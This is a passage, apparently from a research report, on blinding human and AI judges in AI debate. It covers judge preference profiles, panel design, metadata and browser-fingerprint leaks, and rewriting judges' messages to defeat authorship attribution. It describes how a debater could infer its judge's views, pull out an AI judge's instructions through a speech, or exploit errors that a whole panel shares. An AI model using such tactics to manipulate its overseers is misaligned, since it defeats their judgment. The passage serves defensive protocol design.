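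To find out why the judges disagreed, Cao and colleagues asked each one to compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons (excluding two judges that were heavily swayed by the order of the answers). In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all of them found the second plan more specific and every judge with a consistent view found the first more insightful.

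The judges differed more in their priorities. Cao and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each judge's choice from a weighted sum of its attribute comparisons. When they fitted one judge's weights on separate halves of the data, the two sets closely matched, with correlations of 0.911 to 0.986. Weights from different judges correlated at only 0.609 on average. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness, while Gemma-4-31B put following instructions ahead of correctness.

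The weighted model predicted a judge's choices about 82% of the time. It did almost as well when every judge's model used the same attribute comparisons, so a debater could make those comparisons itself and would need only the judge's weights. To estimate the weights, the debater would need either the judge's name and a published profile or a record of the judge's verdicts. It is therefore worth hiding an AI judge's name when several models share the judging.

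These were choices between finished answers, and verdicts on debates may be harder to predict. AI judges also disagree about debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury evaluated 60 debates between different models and was unanimous on only 38.3% of them. The researchers considered the jury too unreliable to use for their main findings.

### Balancing, drawing and mixing judges

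Designers can make knowledge of the pool less useful to debaters by changing who is in it. The simplest way is to recruit equal numbers of each type of judge. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) recruited equal shares of Democrats, Republicans and Independents for its study of comments about vaccine regret. Balancing a pool can require screening many candidates, however. Rahman and colleagues started with 650 to find 68 suitable judges. A pool balanced by party may also be uniform in other ways, such as age, education or experience with paid surveys, and a debater can exploit those instead.

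Balancing the pool also makes blinding more important. In the example above, moving from an 80/20 pool to an even one cuts the blinded debater's win rate from 64% to 57% but raises V from 5 points to 10.5, so clues about the judge's type can help the debater more. Designers who balance a pool but let the judge chat freely with the debaters could lose much of the benefit.

Drawing each judge at random stops a debater from choosing a favourable judge or knowing in advance which one it will get. Over many debates, random drawing also rewards arguments that do well with the pool as a whole. But any one verdict depends on who was drawn. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, cites studies of asylum and immigration cases in which outcomes varied enormously between judges even though courts assigned cases at random. A debater that works out what type of judge it has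 after the draw can still tailor its case. Designers could prevent this by drawing the judge after the last argument, but the judge then couldn't ask questions during the debate.

A mixed panel can remove the debater's uncertainty about judge type. Suppose one judge of each type votes on every debate in the example, and the debater's reward is its share of the votes. X and Y each earn 55% on average and Z earns 57%, so the debater uses Z. Learning the judges' types would not increase its reward, because the mix is the same every time.

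This works only if every judge reads the same arguments. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) models the difference between a politician who sends all voters one public message and one who knows what each group wants and sends private messages. A debate before a panel is like the public campaign, but it becomes targeted if each judge can question the debaters privately. The voting rule also matters. The vaccine study gave each comment to one member of each of three political groups and took the majority view. Under that rule, a debater would need only two votes and could ignore the third group. Rewarding a debater for its share of the votes would give it a reason to address every group.

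Panels drawn at random are easier to arrange, but they give less protection. If three judges are drawn from the even pool and vote independently, with the majority deciding, the value of knowing the panel's make-up falls from 10.5 points to about 6.5. Z also wins 60% of debates instead of 57%, because majority voting amplifies any advantage an argument has with the average judge, including the advantage of a trick that works slightly on everyone.

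This problem is worse with AI judges, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much the error of a panel varies:

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging five judges' verdicts reduces the variance by 80% compared with using one judge if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but by only 4% if ρ is 0.95.

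Measured correlations can be that high. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reported correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model on a difficult set of answer comparisons. The smallest of these models was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Votes from MiniMax models were less correlated, at 0.664 to 0.706. Panels that combined different model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In *SLMJury*, the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. An argument that exploits a shared error can therefore win over most of a panel, even if the judges come from different companies.

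Human panels have done better. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, single human judges reached 57.6% accuracy after a debate, while groups reached 62.5% by majority vote and 65.3% when the votes of more confident members counted more. The study hid the judges' beliefs from the debaters, so we can't tell from these figures whether voting also protects against targeting.

Letting the judges confer may undo some of the benefit of a mixed panel. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, planting a true belief in some copies and a false one in others. When the copies discussed the case after the debate, those in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the minority changed 53.8% of the time and the majority 5.1%. A debater facing such a panel could argue to the majority and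 rely on the discussion to change the minority's answers. Human groups showed no such harm, but discussion didn't help them either. Their accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after.

Discussion did help more varied AI panels, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges were drawn from five models, whereas panels of seven Claude copies got slightly worse. Carro and colleagues also gave the varied judges different demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. They didn't test varied AI panels that vote without discussion, though that would be the better design against a debater that knows the pool.

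## Withholding judge data and standardizing the interface

The software that carries messages between the judge and the debaters can pass on facts that the judge never typed, such as names, times and settings, along with the judge's words. During a debate, a debater built on a language model learns about its judge only from its input, unless it can also look things up.

People who use chat systems rarely see how much of this a model receives. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025), the software developer Willison showed that one request could make ChatGPT print a hidden summary of his earlier chats. The summary included the name on his account, his country, his phone model, the local hour, the age of his account and the average length of his messages. He had first noticed the feature when ChatGPT edited a photo of his dog and added a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he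 lives. A newer version, which The Decoder describes in *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, writes a prose profile of each user and updates it in the background.

If a judge used their own account on such a product, the debater could accidentally receive the judge's profile. Designers can prevent this by writing the debater's whole input themselves. Including only the fields that debaters need is safer than deleting sensitive fields from a full set, because a new field stays out unless someone decides to add it.

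| Part of the input | What it can reveal | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Name or account number | Who is judging, and which earlier debates they judged | Delete names and issue a new random identifier for each debate |
| Profile fields | Age, occupation, politics | Delete them, and write any facts the answer depends on into the question |
| An AI judge's instructions | Its beliefs and priorities | Keep them in a separate input that debaters never receive |
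| Timestamps and time zone | Region, working hours | Delete them and number the turns |
| Reply delay | Whether the judge is a person or a model, and which speeches took effort to read | Release messages at fixed intervals |
| Message length | Patience, writing habits | Set a length limit or use a menu of fixed questions |
| Formatting | Device, writing habits | Convert every message to plain text in one template |
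| Language settings | Country, first language | Use the same language and date format for everyone |
| Stated probabilities | Which side the judge favours | Withhold them until the debate ends |

An AI judge's instructions can be the most damaging item to leak. In the 2026 experiment by Carro's team, the belief planted in the judge's instructions determined most verdicts. A platform could leak the instructions by sending every model the same conversation. A debater might also include a request for them in a speech, much as Willison asked ChatGPT for its hidden summary, and an AI judge that can reply freely might comply.

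The judge's probabilities are easy to overlook as a source of information about the judge because they look like part of the debate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began by stating how likely they thought each answer was, then updated these probabilities every turn, and the debaters could see them. The opening probabilities revealed little because the judges hadn't read the story, and in 91% of debates they were between 45% and 55%. On a question like whether a tax is fair, opening probabilities could show both debaters the judge's opinion before the first speech.

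### Identifiers and devices

Giving a judge a new identifier for each debate stops debaters from linking the judge to a record of earlier verdicts, but details of the judge's device can make that link possible again. Berke, Bacis and colleagues (2024), in *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?*, collected browser data from 8,400 people in the United States. They combined 13 attributes, such as screen size and graphics hardware, into a "fingerprint" for each person, and about 60% of the participants had a unique one.

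The attributes differ in how much they narrow the search. Screen resolution carried 5.51 bits of information, the browser's description of itself 4.61, the time zone 2.06 and the language list 1.73. The attributes overlap, so these figures can't simply be added. If a pool of 18 judges were spread across time zones as this sample was, the time zone alone would supply about half of the information needed to identify one of them. Berke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which half of browsers' fingerprints changed within five days.

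A debater that receives only text won't see any of this unless the platform includes it. Images and links are a less obvious risk. If a debater can place a picture in its argument and the judge's browser fetches it from an outside server, that server receives the browser's description, its language list, and the time of the request. Designers can prevent this by showing the judge only plain text.

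Device data are much more useful for recognizing a person than for inferring their traits. Berke and colleagues trained simple models to predict gender, age, ethnicity, race and income from the 13 attributes. Given one member of a group and one non-member, the models rated the member as more likely to belong between 51.6% and 69.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers didn't ask participants about politics, so the results don't measure how well browser data predict a judge's political views.

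Some individual values are more revealing. People of Hispanic origin made up 11% of the sample but over 45% of those whose browsers listed US Spanish, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 6.6. Making a field less precise doesn't always help, because a broader category can still consist mostly of one type of person. Browsers round a device's memory to the nearest power of two to make devices harder to tell apart, yet people with household incomes under $50,000 were 35% of the sample and more than 60% of those whose browsers reported two gigabytes.

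### Timing and typing

The time of a message is a clue to where its writer lives. A judge who replies at 10:00 Greenwich time is probably not in California, where it is the middle of the night. *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory, 2026) estimates the time zones of Reddit communities using only the number of comments per hour. A simple rule that activity is lowest at about 4 a.m. local time was accurate to within an hour on average. The best method was accurate to under half an hour and needed fewer than a thousand comments.

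Those were whole communities, whose members' odd habits average out. One person's activity is sparser and noisier, and a judge may send only three messages in a debate. But if a judge had a permanent identifier, a debater could pool that judge's timestamps from hundreds of debates, which is another reason to issue a new identifier for each debate.

A language model can't measure a judge's reply delay unless its input contains a time or it can consult a clock, so deleting timestamps is enough to hide the delay from many debaters. Debaters that can run programs may be able to check a clock, so designers also need to release messages to them at fixed intervals long enough for the slowest judge. If judges take three minutes on average but sometimes ten, a ten-minute interval would more than triple the time spent waiting for them.

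Michael and colleagues dealt with information leaking the other way, from the debaters to the judge. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, and debaters took turns after the opening speeches, so the wait for a speech could have given the judge a clue about who was dishonest. The platform therefore held back each speech until both were ready and showed them to the judge together.

Typing rhythm is far more distinctive than reply times, but a debater can see it only if the platform transmits keystrokes as the judge types. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018) tested whether software could tell when someone else had taken over a keyboard. Among 736 people, the software caught 92.25% of impostors within 385 keystrokes. Filling the 750-character message box on Michael's platform would take a judge about twice that many keystrokes.

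This kind of software compares a typist with stored samples from a known person, which a debater would have to obtain first. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) describes a system that works with as few as five earlier sessions. Free writing gives somewhat more protection than copying a set phrase, according to *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024), although differences between experiments make the comparison uncertain. A platform can avoid the problem by sending each message only when the judge has finished it, with no live typing display.

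### Hidden on screen but still in the database

A platform that leaves a name off the page may still let a program retrieve it. In November 2025, reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, were discussing papers on the website OpenReview, which hid authors' and reviewers' names from each other. But a bug in the site's API, the interface through which programs request data, could reveal those names.

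According to the timeline ICLR (2025) published afterwards, the organizers learned of the bug on the morning of 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then someone had collected the details of over 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference, and the data were circulating online. The next day the organizers found that one person had posted comments on 600 papers identifying their reviewers. They also learned of possible attempts by authors and reviewers to collude, and found that outsiders had harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes.

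The organizers had also heard that people might have been using the bug since 11 November, so they couldn't trust any discussion since then. They froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began, and gave each paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. In a later retrospective, ICLR reported that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores. The overall relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to that in earlier years. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but some papers may still have gained or lost unfairly.

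AI debaters have different means of influence from authors who can email a reviewer, but a debate system could leak identities through the same technical failure. Anonymity on OpenReview depended on one permission check, whose failure exposed thousands of people at once. Debate designers can keep the list that matches judges to debates in a separate system that the debate software cannot reach. They can also log in with a debater's permissions and request everything available, since a bug like OpenReview's would not show on the debater's screen.

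A leak does less damage when it exposes no names or comes after reviews are final. In January 2026, an attacker exploited an API flaw in HotCRP, another reviewing platform, and downloaded files from about 500 papers. According to HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026), the flaw gave no access to the names of authors or reviewers. The OpenReview bug also affected ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, but nearly all its reviews were already final. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), the leak could have influenced only a few late reviews. If a judge's name leaks after the verdict, it can't change that verdict, though it may help a debater who meets the same judge again.

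### Removing identity labels between AI agents

The clearest experiment on removing identity from a model's input hides agents' identities from one another and involves no judge. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied groups of AI agents that answer the same question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. A majority vote decides the result. The agents all try to find the right answer and are not assigned sides.

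Usually, an agent's input labels one answer as its own most recent opinion and another as coming from a different agent. Choi and colleagues removed these labels, called the answers "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", and put them in random order. Among cases where the two answers had differed, they measured the share in which the agent adopted the other's answer minus the share in which it kept its own. This difference should average zero for identical agents with no bias.

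With labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the other agent's answer to medical exam questions 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 0.024. Across five models and four sets of questions, labels made agents more inclined to follow the other agent in 18 of the 20 combinations.

The method worked less well in some cases. On the same medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from a gap of 0.151 to one of −0.157, so it favoured its own answer about as strongly as it had favoured the other one. Accuracy stayed roughly the same. Qwen2.5-32B abandoned right answers for wrong ones 64.3% less often on the medical questions, but it also corrected its wrong answers 14.9% less often. Choi and colleagues argue against expecting a general gain in accuracy, because removing a label adds no evidence about the question.

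Hiding a judge who speaks is harder. In the main tests, all the agents in a group were copies of one model with the same persona, so once the labels were removed, little in the text could identify who wrote it. Human judges have their own vocabulary and concerns. The agents also had no reason to work out who wrote an answer, while a debater trained to win could benefit from recognizing its judge. Wang and Luo showed in *ECHO* (2026), using anonymous reviews, that writing can identify its author even without metadata.

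Some of the experiment's results suggest that identity is harder to hide when speakers differ. When the researchers gave the agents different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer, the gap that remained without labels rose from 0.027 to 0.083 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.024 to 0.055 for Qwen2.5-32B. The agents may have recognized their own style. They may also have held different beliefs, which would produce a gap even with perfect anonymity. The measurements don't separate these two explanations.

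### What a silent judge gives up

Designers can remove most of what a judge reveals during the debate by not letting the judge write. A less drastic option is a menu of fixed requests, such as:

- Quote the evidence for your last claim.
- Answer your opponent's last point.
- Define the terms you are using.
- Explain that again more simply.

When judges choose from a fixed list of requests, the wording of each request is the same for every judge, whatever their habits of length, spelling or formatting. Debaters can still learn something about the judge from which requests it chooses. With eight requests, each choice carries at most three bits, so three choices carry at most nine, which in theory could single out one judge among 512. In practice, most choices will depend on what the debaters have just said and will reveal much less about the judge. If every judge sends the same requests in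 the same order, debaters learn nothing about the judge from them.

Michael and colleagues gave their judges much more freedom. On each turn, a judge could use 750 characters to question the debaters, explain how they understood the debate so far, or tell a debater what it still had to prove. The researchers say careful questioning helped draw out the right evidence in some sessions where a single adviser might be lying. But judges could write in every condition of the experiment, so the results don't show how much accuracy would fall if they couldn't.

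A judge's silence probably does less harm in a debate than with a single adviser. Of the wrong verdicts judges reached after hearing one adviser, 52% involved a failure to extract key evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply that evidence without being asked.

Other mistakes are harder to fix without hearing from the judge. In about two dozen debates that ended in the wrong verdict, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of cases and misread the question in 17%. If a judge writes "so the narrator must have known about the letter", the honest debater can correct the misunderstanding. But if the judge selects "Define the terms you are using", the honest debater must guess what went wrong, and may use its limited space explaining something the judge already understood.

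A standard format can also prevent some errors. The judges in this experiment decided when to stop. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, they stopped after a single round, before either debater could rebut the other, and in 8% they stopped right after changing their minds. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round in such cases. A fixed number of rounds would add that round in most of them, and would also stop debaters from treating the judge's decision to continue as a sign of doubt. But judges would have to continue some debates they could have settled sooner.

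### Disclosing expertise while hiding opinions

A debater that knows nothing about its judge doesn't know how much to explain. A layperson may not follow a correct argument that explains too little, while explaining too much to a specialist wastes the specialist's time and some of the debater's word limit. A natural compromise is to tell both debaters how much the judge knows about the subject but not what the judge thinks about it.

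Disclosing what a judge knows can also reveal their opinions, because the two often go together. Suppose a pool of judges is evenly divided over building new nuclear power stations, and 30% of the supporters have technical training compared with 15% of the opponents. Learning that the judge has technical training raises the probability that they are a supporter from 50% to 67%. Learning that they have none lowers it to about 45%. If the platform discloses this one fact in every debate, a debater can guess the judge's opinion correctly 57.5% of the time instead of 50%.

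Job titles would usually reveal more than that. From "reactor engineer", a debater can infer what the judge understands, but also where the judge's salary comes from. A short test of relevant knowledge, reported as one of three levels, gives debaters most of what they need to pitch an explanation at the right difficulty. Disclosing the level can still be unsafe, because a broad category can consist mostly of one type, as with the rounded memory sizes. Designers can check for this by surveying the judge pool's opinions at each level before disclosing anything.

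They can also recruit judges so that every level contains the same mix of opinions. A debater who knows a judge's level then can't infer the judge's opinion from it, even if the two are strongly related in the general population. This requires more screening than balancing the pool as a whole, especially where specialists nearly all agree. In some fields there may be too few dissenting experts to give the top level the same mix.

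There is little direct evidence on whether hiding expertise makes debates worse. In the closest test, a small one, Choi and colleagues measured how often agents adopted medical answers from an agent playing a doctor and from one playing a general assistant. With identity labels, agents adopted the doctor's answers 52.2% of the time and the assistant's 64.3%. Without labels, the figures fell by a third, to 34.8% and 42.9%, so removing the labels didn't reduce the doctor's influence more than the assistant's. But the "doctor" had no more expertise on these questions than the assistant, as both were right about 80% of the time. The test also hid the speaker's expertise, whereas debate designers need to know what happens when the listener's expertise is hidden from the speakers.

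Designers can avoid disclosure altogether by setting one level of explanation for all judges. The instructions might tell debaters to write for a reader with school-level mathematics and to define every technical term, and the designers would recruit only judges who meet that standard. Specialists would have to read some explanations they don't need. Another option is a separate assistant that explains terms to the judge in private. The debaters would never see the judge's requests, but the assistant would also need checking, because a slanted definition could influence the verdict and neither debater could challenge it.

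## Rewriting the judge's questions to remove personal style

A menu of fixed requests hides the judge's style but limits what the judge can ask. Designers can instead let judges write freely and have a language model rewrite each message before the debaters see it, which still removes many clues to the judge's identity. Rewriting removes style (how a person writes) much better than content (what the person asks about).

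### How writing identifies a writer

People choose nouns to suit the subject, but they use small words like "of", "but" and "the" mostly out of habit. Researchers therefore identify a text's writer by counting these function words, along with punctuation marks and the lengths of sentences. ECHO, Wang and Luo's system for identifying anonymous reviewers, measures 122 such habits, including the use of 85 function words, 17 punctuation marks, contractions, hedges, and British or American spelling. To keep subject matter out of these measurements, Wang and Luo blanked out about half of the words, including every noun, adjective and number. The remaining habits alone put the right candidate in the top ten 19.5% of the time, compared with 5.3% by chance.

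Newer systems learn which features to use. A neural network is trained to turn each text into a list of numbers, called a style embedding, so that texts by the same person get similar numbers. The system then identifies a writer by finding the candidate whose known texts have embeddings closest to that of the unknown text. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) shuffled the words in each text to test what one such model, LUAR, relies on. Its accuracy fell from 71.0% to 20.5%, while the accuracy of a model built to capture meaning fell only from 38.5% to 36.0%. LUAR also uses subject matter, since it lost most of its accuracy when Wang and Luo blanked out the topic words.

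General-purpose language models can identify writers with little preparation. According to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), Llama3-70B picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time after seeing one sample from each. The review also describes research that traced AI-written programs to the models that wrote them, so an AI judge's messages may reveal which model is judging.

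Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, show how much these methods depend on having samples of each candidate's writing. Their agent, built on GPT-4.1, read a news article, searched the web and listed 20 possible authors. The real author was on the list 1.2% of the time, compared with 78.1% when the agent could search a prepared database of journalists and their articles.

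A debater that reads one message from an unknown judge is closer to the agent without a database. But a debater trained on thousands of debates with the same few judges could learn each judge's writing style. For a debater trying to infer only the judge's type, a regional word or spelling may be enough, without any earlier samples of the judge's writing.

### From the judge's message to the debaters

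The platform stores the judge's message where the debaters can't reach it. A language model paraphrases the message in neutral language, and another model, or the judge, checks that the paraphrase has the same meaning. If it does, the platform releases the paraphrase to the debaters.

Suppose the debate is about whether a city should charge every household the same fee for rubbish collection, and the judge types:

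> Sorry, but surely a flat fee just clobbers folk who're already skint?? My mum's on a pension – has either of you got proper figures on who'd pay more (NOT averages, please!)

The rewriting model might produce the version below, where bold type marks what a debater can still use:

> How would a flat fee affect **people on low incomes, such as pensioners**? Please provide figures showing **who would pay more**, and **do not use averages**.

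The rewrite removes the slang, the capitals, the doubled question mark and the mention of the judge's mother. A debater can still tell that the judge cares about the effect on poorer people and distrusts averages. The rewrite also turns a stated opinion ("surely a flat fee just clobbers folk") into an open question. This hides the judge's leaning, but it also keeps an honest debater from seeing that the judge holds a belief that may need correcting.

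How much the rewriting model changes the judge's text depends on its instructions. Wang and Luo compared two sets. Under the light instructions, the model had to correct grammar and improve clarity but keep the wording and sentence order. Under the heavy instructions, it had to use its own words in formal academic English while keeping every point, question and request in the same order. Hiding the judge's identity requires something like the heavy instructions, because a lightly corrected sentence still has the judge's vocabulary and rhythm.

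Designers should rewrite every judge's messages with the same model and instructions, because a debater could learn to recognize a judge who had a personal rewriter. They should also rewrite messages that already look neutral. If they rewrote only informal messages, an untouched message would show that its writer is naturally formal.

### How much of the writer survives

Malik and Awan measured the effect of heavy rewriting on three collections of text written before modern AI assistants: personal blogs, workplace emails from Enron, and Reuters news articles. They trained two attribution systems on each writer's original texts. One was LUAR, and the other was a simpler classifier that counts words and short sequences of letters. They then asked a small language model to rewrite other texts by the same people "for clarity and professionalism". The table gives the share of texts each system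 matched to the right writer.

| Texts | Chance | LUAR, original | LUAR, rewritten | Word and letter counts, original | Word and letter counts, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs (50 writers) | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% | 81.0% | 42.5% |
| Email (20 writers) | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% | 93.8% | 65.0% |
| News (25 writers) | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 91.0% | 81.0% |

Rewriting cut LUAR's accuracy by 66.5 percentage points on blogs and 52.5 on email, but by only one point on news, where the change could be due to chance. Each Reuters journalist in the collection covers a particular subject, such as oil prices, and a faithful paraphrase keeps that subject. A judge who raises the same concern in every debate would be just as easy to recognize from rewritten questions.

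The simpler classifier still identified the writer of 42.5% of the rewritten blog posts and 65% of the rewritten emails, probably because it also counts topic words. Names in email signatures had inflated its score on the original emails, but after Malik and Awan removed them, it still scored well above chance on the rewritten emails. Blinding fails whether an attacker identifies the judge through style or content, so designers should evaluate a rewriter by the most successful attacker they can find.

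Light editing does little to hide who wrote a text. Correcting only grammar and spelling reduced the simpler classifier's accuracy on blogs by 5 points, compared with 38.5 for heavy rewriting. The choice of rewriting model seems to matter less. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash reduced LUAR's accuracy by about as much as the small model did, and rewriting removed most of the cues LUAR had been using even when the prompt asked to preserve the author's voice. Language models tend to make different people's writing sound alike, which helps hide a judge.

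Malik and Awan also tested whether rewriting still works when an attacker pools several texts by the same person, this time with 20 bloggers. Eight original texts by the same person were enough for LUAR to identify the writer every time, but with rewritten texts its accuracy levelled off near 50%, however many it had. Malik and Awan conclude that pooling doesn't recover the writer's identity, but 50% is still ten times the accuracy of random guessing.

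Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, are more worried about someone reading many messages together. They argue that messages can each look anonymous and still share small habits that together identify the writer. They cite an experiment on unmodified Reddit comments in which the right author was among the top eight guesses 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16.

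To address this, they choose rewrites as a set. A language model writes several versions of each message, and the system discards the half closest in style to the original. From the rest, it picks versions that make one batch of a person's messages look less like another batch by the same person and more like other people's. In their experiments, this made accounts harder to link than earlier methods did as the batches grew. Debaters always know that the messages within one debate come from the same judge, so the main benefit would be to keep them from recognizing that judge in another debate.

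### Style goes, content stays

ECHO measures style and content separately. Wang and Luo took 298 reviews from F1000, a publishing platform where reviewers sign their names, and removed the names. For each review, they gathered a set of papers (median 414), one of which the reviewer had written. ECHO compared the review with each paper's title and abstract, and with its authors' reply to their own reviewers. The language model GPT-6 Luna then examined the 20 most likely papers more closely.

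With the original reviews, ECHO ranked the reviewer's own paper in the top ten 63.4% of the time. Light rewriting reduced this to 56.7% and heavy rewriting to 49.7%, which is still more than nine times the 5.3% expected by chance. ECHO ranked that paper first for 34.6% of the original reviews and 20.5% of the heavily rewritten ones.

Wang and Luo also measured style and content information in bits. Heavy rewriting cut the style information by about 60%, from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, but reduced the content information only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.09 bits. If the two can be added together, the total fell by only about a fifth.

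The content of a review includes the methods the reviewer asks about, the comparisons they draw and the technical terms they use. A judge's questions about sample sizes or legal precedents are similarly revealing, and a rewriter couldn't remove those details without removing the question. The same problem arises with a judge's politics, which a debater may be able to infer from the topics the judge raises.

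These figures don't carry over directly to debate. Judges may be harder to identify than reviewers, because their questions are shorter than reviews and ECHO could compare each review with the reviewer's own paper and reply. But a pool of judges is usually far smaller than 414, which makes identification easier, and debaters may be more capable than the model in this test. When Wang and Luo replaced GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6 Astra, ECHO ranked the right paper first for 56.4% of the original reviews, up from 34.6%. They tested rewriting only against Luna.

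### Rewriting guided by a test adversary

A plain paraphrase changes the wording everywhere, whether or not a phrase reveals the judge. Designers can instead use a test adversary, a model that tries to identify the judge from the text, and tell the rewriter which clues the adversary used. Zhang and Zhang's agent does this for authorship. It names a likely author, identifies the features behind that guess, such as sentence length or a favourite technical term, and turns them into instructions for the rewriter.

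Other systems of this kind try to hide traits such as age, occupation and location. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TRACE. One model guesses a trait and explains its reasoning step by step, while a second model's attention weights show which words influenced that second model most. A rewriter edits those parts of the text, and the cycle repeats. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) presents SEAL, a small model trained to do both the guessing and the rewriting. Designers could run a model of that size on their own computers, without sending judges' original messages to an outside company.

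Two other systems guide the rewriter without an adversary. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe a writer's tone, vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length from five samples, then told the rewriter to suppress those habits. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reworded students' forum posts in the style of a group of similar writers.

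The table compares the results, and lower numbers mean better protection throughout. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missed identifications.

| Study | Texts | Measure | Original | Plain paraphrase | Guided rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhang | News, one suspected author | F1 | 0.827 | 0.762 | 0.561 |
| Zhang and Zhang | News, no suspect | Author in top three | 15.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
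| Khan and colleagues | Blogs, 10 writers | F1 | 0.665 | 0.366 | 0.260 |
| Khan and colleagues | Online reviews, 9 writers | F1 | 0.768 | 0.294 | 0.208 |
| Li and colleagues | Students' questions | LUAR's score as a multiple of chance | 70.3 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| Yan and colleagues | Invented comments | Traits guessed correctly | 71.2% | Not tested | 28.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | Invented comments | Traits guessed correctly | 62.5% | 55.5% | 43.4% (GPT-4o), 26.3% (SEAL, three rounds) |

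Guided rewriting worked best in Zhang and Zhang's experiment, reducing the agent's accuracy to near chance when there was one suspected author. But the same agent both advised the rewriter and carried out the test. A different attacker might use clues that this agent missed, so designers should test a guided rewriter against adversaries that had no part in guiding it.

Hiding a judge's personal style may not require a detailed description of how the judge writes. Khan and colleagues also told the rewriter only to use a neutral style. The resulting F1 scores were 0.241 on blogs and 0.226 on reviews, about the same as with the detailed description. The plain paraphrases, whose instructions didn't mention style, kept clearly more of the writer's style. An instruction to write neutrally also requires no samples of the judge's writing.

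Li and colleagues' guided method gave worse protection than a plain paraphrase because it kept the style of each student's group while obscuring individual differences, so that researchers could still study how students write. That compromise is wrong for blinding, since debaters most want to know the judge's group. The results are still informative because one of the three collections consists of students' questions, which resemble a judge's messages more closely than blogs do. Rewriting hardly affected an attacker that matched these questions by content. Among students with similar styles, this attacker scored 6.5 times chance on the original questions and 6.3 times chance on plain paraphrases.

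Guidance helps most with personal traits. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a plain paraphrase reduced the share of traits guessed correctly by 7 percentage points, while guided rewriting with GPT-4o reduced it by 19. They illustrate why with the sentence "Debugging life like it's faulty code!", which suggests that the writer is a software developer. The paraphraser replaced "code" with "program", which still suggests a developer. SEAL wrote "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which hides the occupation but loses the joke and some of the meaning.

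Some traits are much harder to hide than others. Against one attacker, Llama2-13B, TRACE cut correct guesses about location from 73.6% to 6.9%, but guesses about income only from 51.3% to 41.3% and about gender from 79.3% to 52.8%. Yan and colleagues point out that traits with few possible values remain easy to guess. If the sample was about half women, though, 52.8% is little better than chance, so the rewriting may have removed nearly all the useful evidence of gender. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues tested political outlook, which also has few common values and would be more useful to most debaters. Designers would have to build an adversary that guesses politics and test the rewriter against it.

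Yan and colleagues also report a stronger result that doesn't apply to debate. They added a short string of text to each comment to make a model refuse when someone asks it to guess the writer's traits. Together with TRACE, this reduced correct guesses by open models to below 5%. But a refusal to name the trait doesn't protect a judge, because nobody asks a debater to state its guess, and it can tailor its argument to a pensioner without writing "the judge is a pensioner".

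They also tried strings that push a model towards a wrong guess. These would be more relevant because a misled debater might tailor its case to the wrong type of judge. One such string cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%, but the team tuned it on the model it was meant to fool. A debater in training could also learn to reverse its guess about a trait with only two values.

### Short messages and debaters that adapt

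Judges' questions are far shorter than most of the texts in these experiments. The messages that Malik and Awan rewrote averaged 190 words, while the 750-character limit on Michael's debating platform allows about 130, and many questions would be much shorter. Short texts are harder to attribute. In *AuthBench* (2026), a test of attribution systems, a system built on Llama-3.1-8B found the right match within its first five guesses for 54.3% of very long documents but only 13.5% of short ones. The best system on short documents reached 18.7%.

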